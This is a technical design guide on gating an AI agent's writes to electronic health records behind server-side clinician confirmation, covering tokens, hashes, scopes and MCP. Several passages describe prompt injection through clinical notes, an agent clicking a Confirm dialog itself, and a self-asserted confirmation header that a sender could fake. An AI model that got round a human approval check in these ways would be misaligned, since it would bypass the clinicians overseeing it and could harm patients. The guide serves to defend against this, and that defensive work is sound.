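The backend has to present an identity to the EHR when it fetches data for the agent. That identity affects which records the agent can reach and whose name appears in the audit log, the EHR's list of who opened or changed what.

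| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's own | Whatever the clinician may access, unless the token is narrower | The clinician, often with little to distinguish the agent's actions |
| A shared service account | Whatever the account may access, regardless of who is asking | The same account for every user |
| An agent identity acting for a named clinician | Ideally, only what both may access | The agent and the clinician |

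The agent can act under **the clinician's own identity**, as ChatEHR's chat interface does. The EHR already controls which charts a doctor may open, so the backend doesn't need to copy those rules, and the agent's access changes when the doctor moves to another department. But an agent with the doctor's full token also inherits the doctor's power to sign prescriptions. And if a patient asks who read their psychiatric notes, the hospital may be unable to tell from the audit log whether the doctor opened them or the agent fetched them while looking for an A1c.

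**A shared service account** is the easiest option to set up, and it works for overnight jobs when no clinician is signed in. However, it gives a receptionist and a surgeon the same access unless the backend recreates the EHR's access rules. Security engineers call this danger the "confused deputy" problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes it as a less-authorised caller inducing a program to misuse its authority. The audit log is also nearly useless on its own, because only the backend can identify who asked for what.

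Duke's security review of Scout shows how a gap in access checks can arise between two systems. An early standalone version relied on the EHR to decide which patients a user could see and did not enforce those limits itself. Duke fixed this before the wider launch, and testers who tried to extract data across patients failed. Yeh and colleagues also report that the review required independently verifiable logs, so Duke now sends copies of prompts and responses to a separate logging system.

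**An agent identity acting for a named clinician.** Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR* describes a version with two tokens, one for the agent and one for the clinician it is acting for. The server rejects any request that doesn't identify the clinician. The audit log records both identities, the tool the agent called and each FHIR operation that followed. According to Fire Arrow, the most common mistake is to lose the clinician's identity between the tool and the FHIR server, so the log names only the agent.

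Fire Arrow's server checks permissions against the clinician's identity alone. Supervised mode needs a stricter check, because the doctor may sign orders and the agent may not. Tallam proposes that authority should only shrink as one party delegates to the next, so that the agent can do only what everyone in the chain may do. Suppose the doctor may read the charts of one clinic's patients, prepare orders and sign them, while the agent may read any chart and prepare orders. When acting for the doctor, the agent can read that clinic's charts and prepare orders, but it cannot read other charts or sign orders.

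Tallam adds that existing policy software usually checks only one member of the chain, typically the most recent caller, so a builder may have to work out the shared permissions in the backend. The tests of Tallam's design cover only its decision-making core, and nobody has yet evaluated the full system with a live agent.

The agent identity is still the best choice where the EHR supports it. Where it doesn't, a builder can use the clinician's token, restrict it to read access and have the backend log every request from the agent.

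### What SMART scopes can and cannot express

SMART on FHIR is the framework behind HL7's app-launch standard. It uses OAuth, a general web standard for granting software limited access to an account. Each access token carries scopes, which specify, in order, whose data the app may access, the type of resource and the permitted actions: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s).

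- **A read:** `patient/Observation.rs` lets the app read and search the current patient's observations, including past A1c results. A filter can restrict this to laboratory observations.
- **A write:** `patient/Observation.c` lets the app create observations for that patient. HL7 points out that an app which needs this scope to add blood pressures can add other observations with it too. It could therefore record a false A1c.

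Replacing `patient` with `user` extends the scope to everything the signed-in user can access, while `system` is for software that runs without a user. An agent working on one chart should get `patient` scopes, because a mistaken request for another patient's results will then fail even if the doctor is allowed to see them.

Filters narrow a scope but don't make it exact. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, the American profile of FHIR, notes that a filtered scope grants access to every resource that matches the filter, even one that also belongs to other categories.

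The main limitation of scopes for supervised mode is that they cannot hold a write until a person approves it. The EHR grants a scope when the app connects, before anyone knows what the agent will propose, and the scope then applies to every matching request until the token expires. With `patient/ServiceRequest.c`, an app could create one A1c order or fifty, whether or not the doctor had clicked Confirm. A server might be able to use a filter to restrict an app to drafts, but the filter couldn't express that a particular doctor had approved a particular draft, so the backend has to enforce the approval requirement itself.

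Alongside the scopes, the EHR also applies its own permissions, which neither SMART nor FHIR provides a way to describe. The EHR can therefore refuse a write that the scope appears to allow, so a builder has to test the connection with a realistic user account to find out exactly what an agent can do.

HL7's rules contain some traps for builders who ask for broad access to save time:

- `patient/*.cruds` permits reading and writing every type of resource, including types that the EHR adds later.
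- `offline_access` lets an app renew its token after the user has gone home. An agent that works only while a doctor is supervising it shouldn't need this.
- There is no separate scope for a transaction, so the server should check every request inside it.

### Unfinished standards for agents

OAuth token exchange lets software obtain a token for acting on someone else's behalf. Builders can use it today to give an agent an identity, but health systems have no settled way to describe the agent, the clinician it acts for and the limits on what it may do.

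The US government's page *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes identity, authorisation and delegation as "still evolving". It suggests using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, with FHIR for reads, searches and "write proposals". In one example, an agent may propose an order, but a human must still sign it off. MCP-I, a community extension, addresses identity, while A2A, a separate standard, covers agents that work with other agents. The page presents them as promising but unfinished, so a hospital can't yet require vendors to follow one agreed method.

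*SMART Permission Tickets*, an early draft that HL7 has not authorised for publication, is closer to what an EHR would need. A trusted organisation signs a ticket that names a person and is tied to one app. The FHIR server checks the signature, issues a token with reduced permissions and records the named person in its audit log. A similar ticket could name a doctor and an agent. But the draft aims to grant access immediately, without a login page, and it has no step for a person to approve a particular write. Even if EHR vendors adopted it, supervised mode would still need its own gate.

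Until the standards settle, builders should keep identity code separate from the tools, so that changing the identity method doesn't require rewriting every tool.

### Giving the agent narrow tools

A tool's design determines how much the model can get wrong. With a general tool such as `fhir_create`, the model supplies the entire FHIR resource, including its type, patient and status. The same tool could therefore record a blood pressure, prescribe an opioid or mark an order as active, and the backend would have to inspect each resource to decide which of the hospital's rules applies.

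With `record_blood_pressure`, the model supplies two numbers. The backend builds the FHIR resource and can reject a systolic pressure of 1,200. The tool also corresponds to one line on the hospital's list of writes, so the hospital can easily decide whether the tool goes through the gate. Fire Arrow recommends specific tools for reads too, such as `lookup_recent_observations` instead of a general search.

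Narrow tools take more work to build, and an agent limited to them can't handle a task that nobody anticipated. A tool that returns a summary can also leave out something important. If a medication summary omits allergies, for example, the agent needs another tool to find them and may not call it. A builder may reasonably allow some flexibility in tools that only read data. The drawbacks of narrow tools are worth accepting for writes, because the hospital has never classified a write that nobody anticipated.

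**Tools that can only propose.** In supervised mode, the agent should propose a gated write through a tool such as `propose_lab_order`, which saves the proposal in the backend's own database and has no credential for writing to the EHR. The agent has no tool that commits a proposal. The tool should not reply "success", because the model may then tell the doctor that it has ordered the test.

In Fire Arrow's example tool, `record_blood_pressure(patient_id, systolic, diastolic)`, the model supplies the patient's identifier. This adds unnecessary risk, because the model might copy an identifier from a relative's details in a note or follow an instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection). Fire Arrow relies on the server to block access to the wrong patient, but a permission check based on the doctor's identity won't catch the error if the doctor treats both patients.

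It is safer for the backend to take `patient_id`, the encounter and the doctor's name from the session than to accept them from the model as tool parameters. Some tools still need an identifier from the model, such as the number of a result to open, and the backend should then check that the result belongs to the session's patient. If a doctor asks the agent to prepare 40 renewals for 40 patients, the backend can run a separate session for each one.

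### Preventing duplicate orders

Software often repeats a request when it gets no reply. Suppose the agent proposes an A1c order and the backend saves it, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the agent. The agent tries again, and the doctor has two identical proposals to review. If the same thing happens when the backend sends a confirmed order to the EHR, the patient could have two orders after a single confirmation.

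An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action, prevents retries from repeating that action. Every retry carries the same key. The first time the backend receives a key, it carries out the action and saves the result. When the key arrives again, the backend returns the saved result. If the key arrives with different contents, such as a different dose, the backend should reject the request. Fire Arrow recommends requiring a key for every write tool.

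The software that runs the tool calls should create the idempotency key, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt. This prevents duplicates when a request is resent after a dropped connection. But a model may also call the tool again after an error, and that call looks like a new action and gets a new key. So the backend should also search for a pending proposal with the same patient, encounter and test. It shouldn't silently discard a request that matches one, because doctors sometimes want the same test twice, as when they repeat a heart-damage marker a few hours apart. The backend can return the existing proposal, require the agent to give a reason before it creates another, and show that reason to the doctor.

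For the final write, the backend needs a key that stays with the proposal and that the EHR recognises. FHIR's "conditional create" adds a resource only if a search finds no match, so the backend can put the proposal's identifier on the order and use it as the search criterion. Not every server supports this. Without it, a backend that loses contact with the EHR should search for the order before resending it, and ask a person to check if it's still unclear whether the first attempt went through.

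## Why the browser cannot enforce the confirmation

Even when the agent can only make proposals, software has to prevent any commit before a doctor's decision. The browser cannot enforce this rule, although the web page the doctor is already using is the easiest place to put it. In a demonstration, a page that shows the proposed A1c order, asks the doctor to confirm it in a dialog, and sends it on only after a click looks exactly like supervised mode.

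However, the dialog controls only the requests that this page sends. The page places an order by sending a message to the backend, which passes it to the EHR, and other software can send the same message. The EHR's interface checks a request's credentials and permissions, but not whether anybody saw a dialog first. The hospital therefore knows that orders from this page followed a click, but can't assume the same of every order the agent prepared.

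### A well-known design mistake

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this mistake as a server relying on the client (the software on the user's side, here the web page) to carry out a protection meant for the server. In MITRE's example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change an address. The client sends the second command only after a successful login, so the server does not check that the sender has logged in. Someone who alters the client can therefore change the address without logging in. MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client makes.

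Developers still rely on the client for security checks that the server should enforce. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 285 vulnerabilities, some from June 2026. In one that GCVE dates to February 2026, users of a file-sharing tool could put a password on a shared file, but the recipient could download the file without it. The page includes only flaws that somebody reported and classified this way, so the count is a poor measure of how common they are.

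The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also tells developers never to let a client-side check decide who gets access. The server should check every request, whatever its source, because an attacker needs only one unchecked route.

Nearly all of a hospital's doctors probably won't tamper with their own browsers, but a browser-only gate can also fail when nobody is attacking it.

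### How a browser-only gate fails in ordinary use

Other software can send writes to the same backend address as the web page without showing the confirmation dialog. The hospital might add a phone app, or a second vendor might connect its own software, and the developers might never build the dialog. The backend would then receive writes that no clinician had confirmed. An old version of the app can cause the same problem after the hospital has added the dialog everywhere else.

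The confirmation dialog is code that the browser has to load and run. If a script error crashes it, some pages stop and others submit the form without confirmation, depending on how the developer handled errors.

A browser tab can be out of date. If a doctor opens the page at eight in the morning and the hospital starts requiring confirmation for referrals at noon, a tab left open still runs the morning's code and doesn't show the confirmation prompt. The proposal can also change after the tab loads it. If the tab shows metformin 500 mg and the agent has since revised the dose to 1,000 mg, the doctor's click may commit a dose the doctor never saw.

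An agent that prepares prescription renewals overnight has no browser page open. If a confirmation dialog is the only safeguard, the job either stops or commits the renewals without a clinician's confirmation.

Some agents operate a web browser much as a person does. Software gives the model a screenshot or the contents of the page, and the model replies with an instruction to click or type. If the agent works in a browser where the doctor has signed in, it can press Confirm like any other button. This can happen without a malfunction or an attack, because an agent told to "get the A1c ordered" may treat the confirmation dialog as one more step in the task.

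A simple server check won't catch the last of these failures, because the request comes from the doctor's own session and looks the same as one that follows a human click. An article published by Health Samurai, which makes FHIR server software, argues that there is no human in the loop if the agent can supply the evidence of consent itself. An agent that operates a browser should therefore sign in under its own identity, without permission to confirm writes. If it must share the doctor's session, confirmation has to require something the agent can't provide, such as a touch on a physical security key.

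### Prompts and agent frameworks

Builders sometimes put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. Telling the model to wait for the doctor's approval is as weak a safeguard as telling it to respect permissions. As the Health Samurai article points out, anyone who can put text in front of the model can influence what it does, including whoever wrote a clinical note, a scanned letter or a portal message. Tallam therefore recommends controlling the agent's actions from outside the model. An injected instruction may still change what the agent tries to do, but the attempt fails if the agent lacks the authority. The prompt is still useful for telling the model to explain that an order is waiting for approval.

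An agent framework is a software library that runs the cycle of model replies and tool calls. Many frameworks can pause before a chosen tool runs and wait for a person to approve. This is better than a browser dialog because the pause usually happens on a server and the model can't override it. But it covers only the calls that go through the framework, and only if the framework applies the setting correctly. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026), a January changelog entry for its agent framework, reports that human confirmation "now correctly applies" to certain tools. Before the fix, a developer could apparently have marked such a tool as needing approval and still had it run without a pause.

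OWASP advises developers against relying on a framework's defaults or using any one framework as the only control. Developers can still use the pause to organise the agent's work, as long as the commit has its own check.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, so a buyer might expect it to settle the question of approval. In MCP, the client is a connector inside the application that runs the model, and the server offers the tools. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) shows that the schedule for the next version was still being organised in November.

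The specification separates what software "must" do from what it "should" do. The table draws on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Elicitation* (2026). Elicitation means that a server asks the user for something through the client.

| Who, and when | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Client, when the model calls a tool | Distrust a tool's labels about its own behaviour, unless the server is trusted | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs first, and log the call |
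| Client, when a server asks the user something | Show which server is asking, and offer ways to decline and cancel | Make clear what the server wants and why |
| Server | Validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | Use encrypted web links outside development |

The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe a particular way of involving the user. A client could therefore place every order without asking anyone and still meet all the requirements. The specification does require the server to control access.

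The previous version's overview, in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), sounded stricter because it stated that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the specification treats "must" as binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The same page says that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a consultancy's guide, adds that MCP's authorisation layer is optional, so a builder can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling.

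Elicitation resembles a built-in confirmation step and has two modes. In form mode, the client shows a form and reports whether the user accepted, declined or closed it. The server cannot verify this report, and a faulty client could report "accept" without showing the form. Servers must not use form mode to ask for passwords or other credentials, so they can't use it to ask a doctor to sign in again with a password.

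In URL mode, the client sends the user to an external web page, which could be hosted by the hospital's backend. An "accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server has to check separately whether the user finished there. This suits supervised mode better, because the doctor can sign in and confirm on the backend's own page. The server must tie the request to a particular user, and the link must not open a page that is already signed in, or anyone with the link could act as the doctor.

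URL mode has been part of MCP only since November 2025, and its design may still change. Both kinds of elicitation also take place during a tool call, but a doctor may not review an order until the end of the clinic. A tool that only saves a proposal avoids this problem.

Another option is a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* puts approval there and requires every component to refuse a call if an error occurs. A gateway built this way blocks the order when it fails, whereas a failed browser script may let the order through. However, the gateway protects the record only if the agent has no other route to the EHR.

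### What the browser is still for

The doctor still needs a screen to see the proposal, edit it and record a decision. The page can also catch simple mistakes, such as a missing dose, before they reach the server. MITRE notes that such checks give users useful feedback and can help detect attacks. If the server receives an order that the page should have blocked, either the page has a bug or the request came from somewhere else, and someone should find out which.

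The backend can also use the browser to prompt the doctor to sign in again before a risky write. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells sign-in software, points out that without this step, an agent's credential is trusted as much for a deletion as for a read. The browser only collects the fingerprint or code, and a server has to verify it.

The prompt should look different from an ordinary login. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, written mainly for banks, describes malware that shows a false login error to get the user to enter a second code, then uses that code to approve a payment. A doctor who thinks a session has expired could approve a prescription in the same way. The prompt should therefore name the patient, the drug and the dose.

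### What the server cannot know about the screen

Moving the rule to the server leaves a serious problem. When the server receives a request from Dr Lee's session to confirm a proposal, it can check the session and the proposal, but it cannot check whether Dr Lee read anything or whether the screen showed what the proposal contains. Arguably, the server enforces only a click. A display bug could cut off the end of a long dosing instruction, and a malicious browser extension could replace one number with another.

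The sceptic is right about the limits of the evidence, but a browser-only gate has the same two problems as a server gate and can also be bypassed. With a server gate, an unwanted order needs a confirmation from an authorised clinician's session, so a forgotten phone app or an overnight job cannot place one. Builders can reduce the remaining risk in three ways, each with a drawback.

The server can use the stored proposal to generate the summary that the doctor reads, instead of letting the model or the page describe it. OWASP calls the underlying principle "What You See Is What You Sign" and recommends generating and storing the important details on the server. This prevents the agent from describing one order and proposing another. It adds almost no time for the doctor, but someone has to create and test a template for each kind of write.

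A confirmation page doesn't help if something alters it after it reaches the browser. A recent MCP extension lets servers supply their own interfaces. SecurityWeek reports that it brings ordinary web risks, including stored cross-site scripting, in which a page runs code that somebody has hidden in saved text. A patient's message could contain such code, so the backend must ensure that the page displays record text without running any code in it.

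A second factor, such as a fingerprint or a touch on a security key, is good evidence that a person was present, and it stops an agent that can only click and type. US prescribers already need two factors to sign electronic prescriptions for controlled substances. But a second factor does not protect against a falsified screen, because a doctor who believes the screen will still supply the fingerprint.

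The backend can send the order details to the doctor's phone, where the doctor approves the order. An altered page on the workstation can't change what the phone shows. The FIDO Alliance (2020), an industry group for sign-in standards, describes this kind of confirmation as showing the user the details held by the server and collecting a response to that one transaction. Its examples are payments, where mainly the amount and the payee matter. A prescription has a drug, dose, route, frequency and duration, and its safety may depend on an allergy or kidney result that doesn't fit on the phone's screen. The doctor can check on the phone that the order is the one they meant to approve, but they still need the chart to judge whether it is appropriate.

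Each extra step takes little time, but the time adds up. For the doctor who has 30 minutes a day to review 60 proposals, a second factor that takes 5 seconds each time uses 5 of those minutes. A separate device that takes 15 seconds each time uses 15 minutes, which halves the time left for reading. These timings are illustrative, and a hospital should measure its own, since gloves, shared workstations and poor phone reception could lengthen them.

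Asking for the second factor once per session would save most of that time, but OWASP warns that malware could then use the one approval for any transaction. An agent operating the browser could do the same without malware. A reasonable compromise is to use server-written summaries for every gated write and require a second factor for the drugs and procedures that could do the most harm. A separate device is worth the delay only where a wrong order would be very serious and the hospital has reason to distrust the workstation.

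## Building the confirmation gate on the server

The confirmation gate is server code between the stored proposals and the component that can write to the EHR. It tracks each proposal and, just before a commit, checks that the clinician's confirmation still applies. Most of the implementation work goes into this check, because the proposal, the record and the patient can all change after the clinician clicks Confirm.

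This case, including its times and limits, is illustrative. At 9:00 a hospital patient's blood potassium comes back at 3.1 mmol/L. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0, and both low and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The agent proposes a single 40 mEq oral dose of potassium chloride. (One milliequivalent, or mEq, of potassium is one millimole.) Dr Lee opens the proposal at 9:10 and confirms it at 9:12, but the connection to the EHR is down, so the order has to wait.

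### Six states and who can change them

A proposal is always in one of six states: proposed, under review, confirmed, committed, rejected or expired. The server permits only the state changes in the table, so a proposal cannot, for example, go directly from proposed to committed.

| Change | Who may cause it | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| New → proposed | The agent, through a proposing tool | Checks the format, takes the patient from the session and stores version 1 |
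| Proposed → under review | A clinician who may sign this type of write | Shows the stored version and notes who opened it |
| Under review → under review | The reviewing clinician, by editing | Stores the edit as a new version and shows that version |
| Under review → proposed | The clinician, by closing it undecided, or the server after a period of inactivity | Makes it available to other clinicians |
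| Under review → confirmed | The reviewing clinician | Runs the checks and issues a confirmation token |
| Confirmed → under review | The server, when a check fails | Cancels the token and shows what changed |
| Confirmed → committed | The commit component | Repeats the checks, uses up the token and sends the write to the EHR |
| Any of the first three states → rejected | A clinician who may sign this type of write | Cancels any token and saves the reason |
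| Any of the first three states → expired | The server, when time runs out or a newer proposal replaces this one | Cancels any token and tells the responsible clinician |

Committed, rejected and expired are final. Stopping a committed potassium order takes a new write with its own confirmation.

To change a proposed dose, the agent must submit a new proposal, and the server expires the old one. If a doctor then clicks approve in a browser that still shows the old dose, the server refuses the approval instead of applying it to a new dose the doctor hasn't seen.

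*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets the agent continue other work during the review and sends a notification after the decision. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), if an agent asks for an immediate write but is only allowed to request it, not execute it, the server saves a draft and returns a code giving the reason. This keeps a mistaken or manipulated request out of the record but adds an item to a reviewer's queue.

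### What the server checks

The sketch below contains the whole gate apart from error handling. `require` stops the procedure and refuses the request if its condition is false or the server cannot check it.

```
confirm(clinician, proposal, version_on_screen):
    require signed_in(clinician)
    require proposal.state == UNDER_REVIEW
    require proposal.reviewer == clinician
    require proposal.version == version_on_screen
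    run_checks(clinician, proposal)
    proposal.state = CONFIRMED
    queue_commit(new_token(clinician, proposal.id,
                           hash(proposal.write), now + 5 minutes))

commit(token):
    proposal = load(token.proposal_id)
    require proposal.state == CONFIRMED
    require hash(proposal.write) == token.hash
    run_checks(token.clinician, proposal)
    require claim(token)           # unexpired and unused, in one step
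    send_to_ehr(proposal.write, key = proposal.id)
    proposal.state = COMMITTED     # only after the EHR accepts the write

run_checks(clinician, proposal):
    require may_sign(clinician, proposal)
    require proposal.write.patient == proposal.session.patient
    require sources_unchanged(proposal)
    require preconditions_hold(proposal)
```

At commit, the server therefore has to establish six things:

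1. **Clinician:** a signed-in person gave the confirmation, and that person's account is still active and may sign this write for this patient.
2. **Patient:** the order names the patient whose chart was open when the task began.
3. **Token:** it has not expired and nobody has used it.
4. **Content:** the order is identical to the one the clinician confirmed.
5. **Record:** the entries that the proposal changes or relies on are still the same versions.
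6. **Clinical preconditions:** the facts that justified the order are still true, including any that arrived after the confirmation.

The token goes from the confirming code to the commit component on the server. Neither the agent nor the browser needs a copy.

The answers should come from the systems that hold the facts, and the agent should have no way to supply them itself. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent trying to prescribe a controlled substance. The agent has to collect signed statements from the EHR, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks the prescriber's federal licence. Each statement expires and applies to one intended prescription, and a central server verifies the signatures before it authorises anything. The agent can't fake a clean interaction check because it can't produce the signature. But the signature shows only where the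 answer came from, and an outdated interaction database can still sign a wrong answer.

### Tying the token to the exact order

If the server recorded only that "Dr Lee approved proposal 817", the approval would still apply if the proposal's contents later changed. The server prevents this with a hash, a short string computed from the data that in practice changes whenever the data does. When Dr Lee confirms, the server hashes the complete order, including the patient, drug, dose, unit, route and frequency, and saves the hash with the token. At commit it hashes the order again and compares the two hashes.

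Suppose that at 9:13 a bug in the code that formats doses drops a decimal point, changing 40.0 to 400 in the stored order. The token is genuine and unused, and Dr Lee is authorised to prescribe potassium. But the hashes differ, so the server refuses the commit, cancels the token and returns the proposal to review. It should also alert an engineer, since no software should alter a confirmed order.

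The hash should cover the FHIR resource that the backend will send, because converting an internal format to FHIR could introduce the same error. In *ClinGuard*, the signed authorisation covers the hash of the finished action and the versions of the policies applied to it. The server must also write out the data in a fixed format before hashing it. Otherwise, two copies of the same order with their fields in a different sequence would produce different hashes, and the gate would refuse valid orders.

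In *Agent-First Tool API*, the server saves the complete request when it asks for approval, then executes the saved copy. The commit message only has to identify the approved proposal, so it can't be used to change the dose. Builders should combine this method with the hash, which detects changes to the saved copy.

Neither method detects a bad order. If the agent had proposed 400 mEq and Dr Lee had confirmed it, the hashes would match.

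### Using the token once

A confirmation for one dose must not produce two orders. Software can easily try to use a token twice, for example when a doctor double-clicks or a message queue delivers the same job again. If the server checks that the token is unused and marks it as used in separate steps, both attempts can pass the check before either marks the token. The patient then has two orders totaling 80 mEq.

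The server avoids this by checking the token and marking it as used in one atomic database operation, meaning that no other operation can come between the two steps. The operation marks the token only if it is unused and unexpired, then returns the number of tokens it changed. The job goes ahead if that number is one. For any replay the number is zero, and the server refuses it.

A lost reply from the EHR remains a problem, because the server has already used up the token and can't tell whether the order went through. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated record system on 60 cases where the write went through but the reply timed out. With one model, ordinary retries created 51 duplicates, compared with 5 when the agent decided for itself what to do. MedGuard, a layer that compares the record before and after the write, created none with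 any of nine model configurations.

However, MedGuard's method works only if the new entry is visible when the software looks for it. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid the committed write from the verification read, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tasks. Searching by the proposal's identifier has the same weakness, because it can't find an entry that the EHR isn't showing yet. Until a person has established what happened, the proposal should remain confirmed with a visible warning, so that nobody orders the potassium again.

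### Two kinds of expiry

The token and the proposal need separate time limits. The token should last only minutes, because a commit normally follows the confirmation almost immediately. If the EHR is unavailable for an hour, Dr Lee should look at the patient's results again before the order goes out.

How long a proposal lasts can depend on what it is for. A proposal for a potassium dose might expire after four hours, and one for a routine A1c after two weeks. The server has to check expiry against its own clock, since a workstation's clock can be wrong. It also has to send a notification when a proposal expires. Otherwise, a patient with low potassium could go untreated because nobody opened the proposal.

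Short time limits reduce the chance that an order is out of date, but they cannot rule it out. At 9:15 Dr Lee's token is valid for another two minutes, even though the order may have become out of date in the previous three.

### Version checks, and what they miss

FHIR servers that keep versions of a record entry can label each version with an ETag. Software that updates the entry includes an If-Match header with the ETag of the version it last retrieved. If the entry has changed since then, the server rejects the update with status code 412. HL7 describes this as a way to prevent lost updates, in which one person's change overwrites another's.

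Suppose the patient already had a potassium order and the agent proposed raising its dose. A colleague stops that order at 9:11, which changes it from version 3 to version 4. When the backend sends the increase with If-Match set to version 3, the EHR rejects it. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* documents this behaviour in a commercial service. HL7 allows servers to require If-Match but doesn't oblige them to, so a builder has to test whether the hospital's EHR rejects an outdated change.

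The potassium order in the main example is new, so If-Match has no earlier version to compare it with. At 9:14 the laboratory files a second potassium result of 5.2, slightly above normal. At 9:15 the connection to the EHR comes back and the backend tries to commit the order. The token is valid and the hash matches. The 3.1 result that Dr Lee relied on is also unchanged, because the laboratory stored the 5.2 as a separate Observation. A gate that checked only versions would allow an order for 40 mEq of potassium for a patient whose level is already slightly high.

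To catch this, the server has to repeat the search that the order was based on, which is for the patient's latest potassium result. The result at 9:15 differs from the one Dr Lee saw, so the server refuses the commit, cancels the token and returns the proposal to review with both results displayed. A FHIR search result has no ETag, so the backend compares the identifiers and version numbers of the entries that the search returns.

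Outdated suggestions were a problem before language models. GitHub user dennispatterson (2018) raised the issue in *Managing resource contention* for CDS Hooks, a standard for showing outside software's suggestions inside an EHR. If a doctor accepted a suggested update late, it could overwrite someone else's change, and the standard had no equivalent of If-Match. A follow-up comment limited the issue to entries already saved in the record, which excludes new orders like the potassium dose.

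One way to decide which changes should stop a commit is to check whether anything the agent read has since changed. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes tokens that carry a hash of the data behind a decision and cannot be redeemed if that data has changed. This covers facts that nobody thought to write a rule about. But in intensive care, new heart rates and blood pressures arrive constantly, so an agent that had read the vital signs could rarely commit an order.

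The other is for clinicians to write down the conditions that matter for each type of order. For the potassium dose they might be:

- The latest potassium result is the one the doctor saw.
- The laboratory reported it within the past 12 hours.
- The patient has no other active potassium order.

Such rules cause fewer needless refusals, but they miss whatever their writers left out, and they can be wrong. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's written instructions into rules that software can enforce, including rules for record writes. One early rule contradicted the written policy by blocking urgent orders even when the user had asked for them, and a later version replaced it. Named conditions are probably the better choice for most orders. A hospital can reserve comparing everything for rare, high-risk orders, where a second review is a small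 burden compared with the harm of a mistake.

*ClinGuard* instead freezes the input data before the agent proposes an action, hashes the frozen copy and checks the proposal against it. An investigator can then see exactly what data the system had at the time. But a check against the 9:00 data alone would still approve the potassium at 9:15, so a gate needs a fresh reading for the decision as well as the frozen copy for the record.

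Even with a fresh reading, a result can arrive after the server's last check and before the EHR accepts the order. Unless the EHR runs the checks and saves the order as one operation, the server can only keep that gap short.

### When a check cannot run

If the search for the latest potassium result times out, the server can't check whether the dose is still appropriate. It should fail closed, which means refusing the commit when it cannot complete a check. Under *ClinGuard*, unresolved uncertainty can never lead to approval, and this is one of the rules that no hospital may loosen.

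Some checks fail without an error message when data is missing. If the search finds no potassium result, the rule "refuse if the latest potassium is above 5.0" lets the order through, while "allow only if there is a recent result and it is below 3.5" refuses it. Allergy checks raise the same problem because, as the article in Health Samurai points out, an empty allergy list and a recorded "no known allergies" mean different things clinically.

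The article also warns about servers that silently ignore a search filter they don't recognise. If the EHR dropped the filter for potassium, the "latest result" could be a sodium of 138. The backend should therefore check that the result is a potassium measurement for the right patient, in the expected unit.

Failing closed can do harm, since a patient with a potassium of 3.1 may need the dose soon. The server should immediately show Dr Lee which check failed, and Dr Lee can then place the order directly in the EHR, where the usual safeguards apply. Builders shouldn't add a "skip checks" button to the agent's route, because staff would rely on it whenever the system was slow.

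### When the clinician edits the proposal

If Dr Lee decides that 20 mEq is enough and edits the order, the server saves the edited order as version 2, checks its format, reruns the clinical checks and produces a new summary for Dr Lee to confirm. When Dr Lee confirms version 2, the server creates a token containing the hash of that version, and any token for version 1 stops working.

The server should require doctors to confirm every edit they make, even though they have just typed it. One extra keystroke turns 20 into 200, and a change that looks harmless can have other consequences, as when a new route of administration requires a different product. The rule should also cover edits to comments, because the server has no way to determine which words in a free-text instruction matter clinically.

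The server should keep both the agent's proposal and the doctor's edited version. Otherwise the record will show the doctor's 20 mEq as the agent's proposal, and the hospital will lose its best data on how often doctors correct the agent. The same applies when a doctor edits an order that is confirmed but still waiting for the EHR. The server cancels the token and returns the proposal to review before it accepts the change.

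### HealthClaw Guardrails

HealthClaw Guardrails is an open-source server-side gate. It is a proxy server that receives the agent's requests and controls what reaches the FHIR server. Eugene Vestel describes it in the *Health Samurai* article.

The agent gets separate tools for proposing and committing. `fhir_propose_write` checks a write and returns a preview without saving anything. `fhir_commit_write` tries to save it. In Vestel's demonstration, an agent asks to record a blood pressure:

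1. It calls the commit tool without a write token. The proxy answers with code 401, which means that the request lacks valid credentials.
2. It obtains a write token and tries again. The proxy answers with 428, which means that a required condition is missing, in this case a human confirmation.
3. After a person confirms, the proxy sends the blood pressure to the FHIR server.

Actions outside the record, such as phone calls, text messages and submitted forms, have stricter controls. The commit tool only submits the action and reports it as awaiting confirmation. The proxy carries out the action only with a single-use approval from a separate path that the agent's tools cannot reach. It claims the approval atomically so that nobody can replay it.

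An earlier version protected these actions with the header `X-Human-Confirmed: true`, a line of text that the sender attaches to a request. The developers removed it from outside actions because the sender can write that line whether or not a person has confirmed anything. They kept it for clinical writes, where they describe it as a compensating control that doesn't prove a human acted. HealthClaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it "a pattern demonstration rather than a production-grade confirmation mechanism". The same page states that an agent cannot get past the check on its own, which is true only if the agent cannot set the header.

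The developers are unusually open about this weakness, but their priorities are questionable. Vestel's reason for the stricter route is that outside actions are irreversible. A prescription can also be irreversible once a nurse has given the drug, yet HealthClaw gives it weaker protection than a text message.

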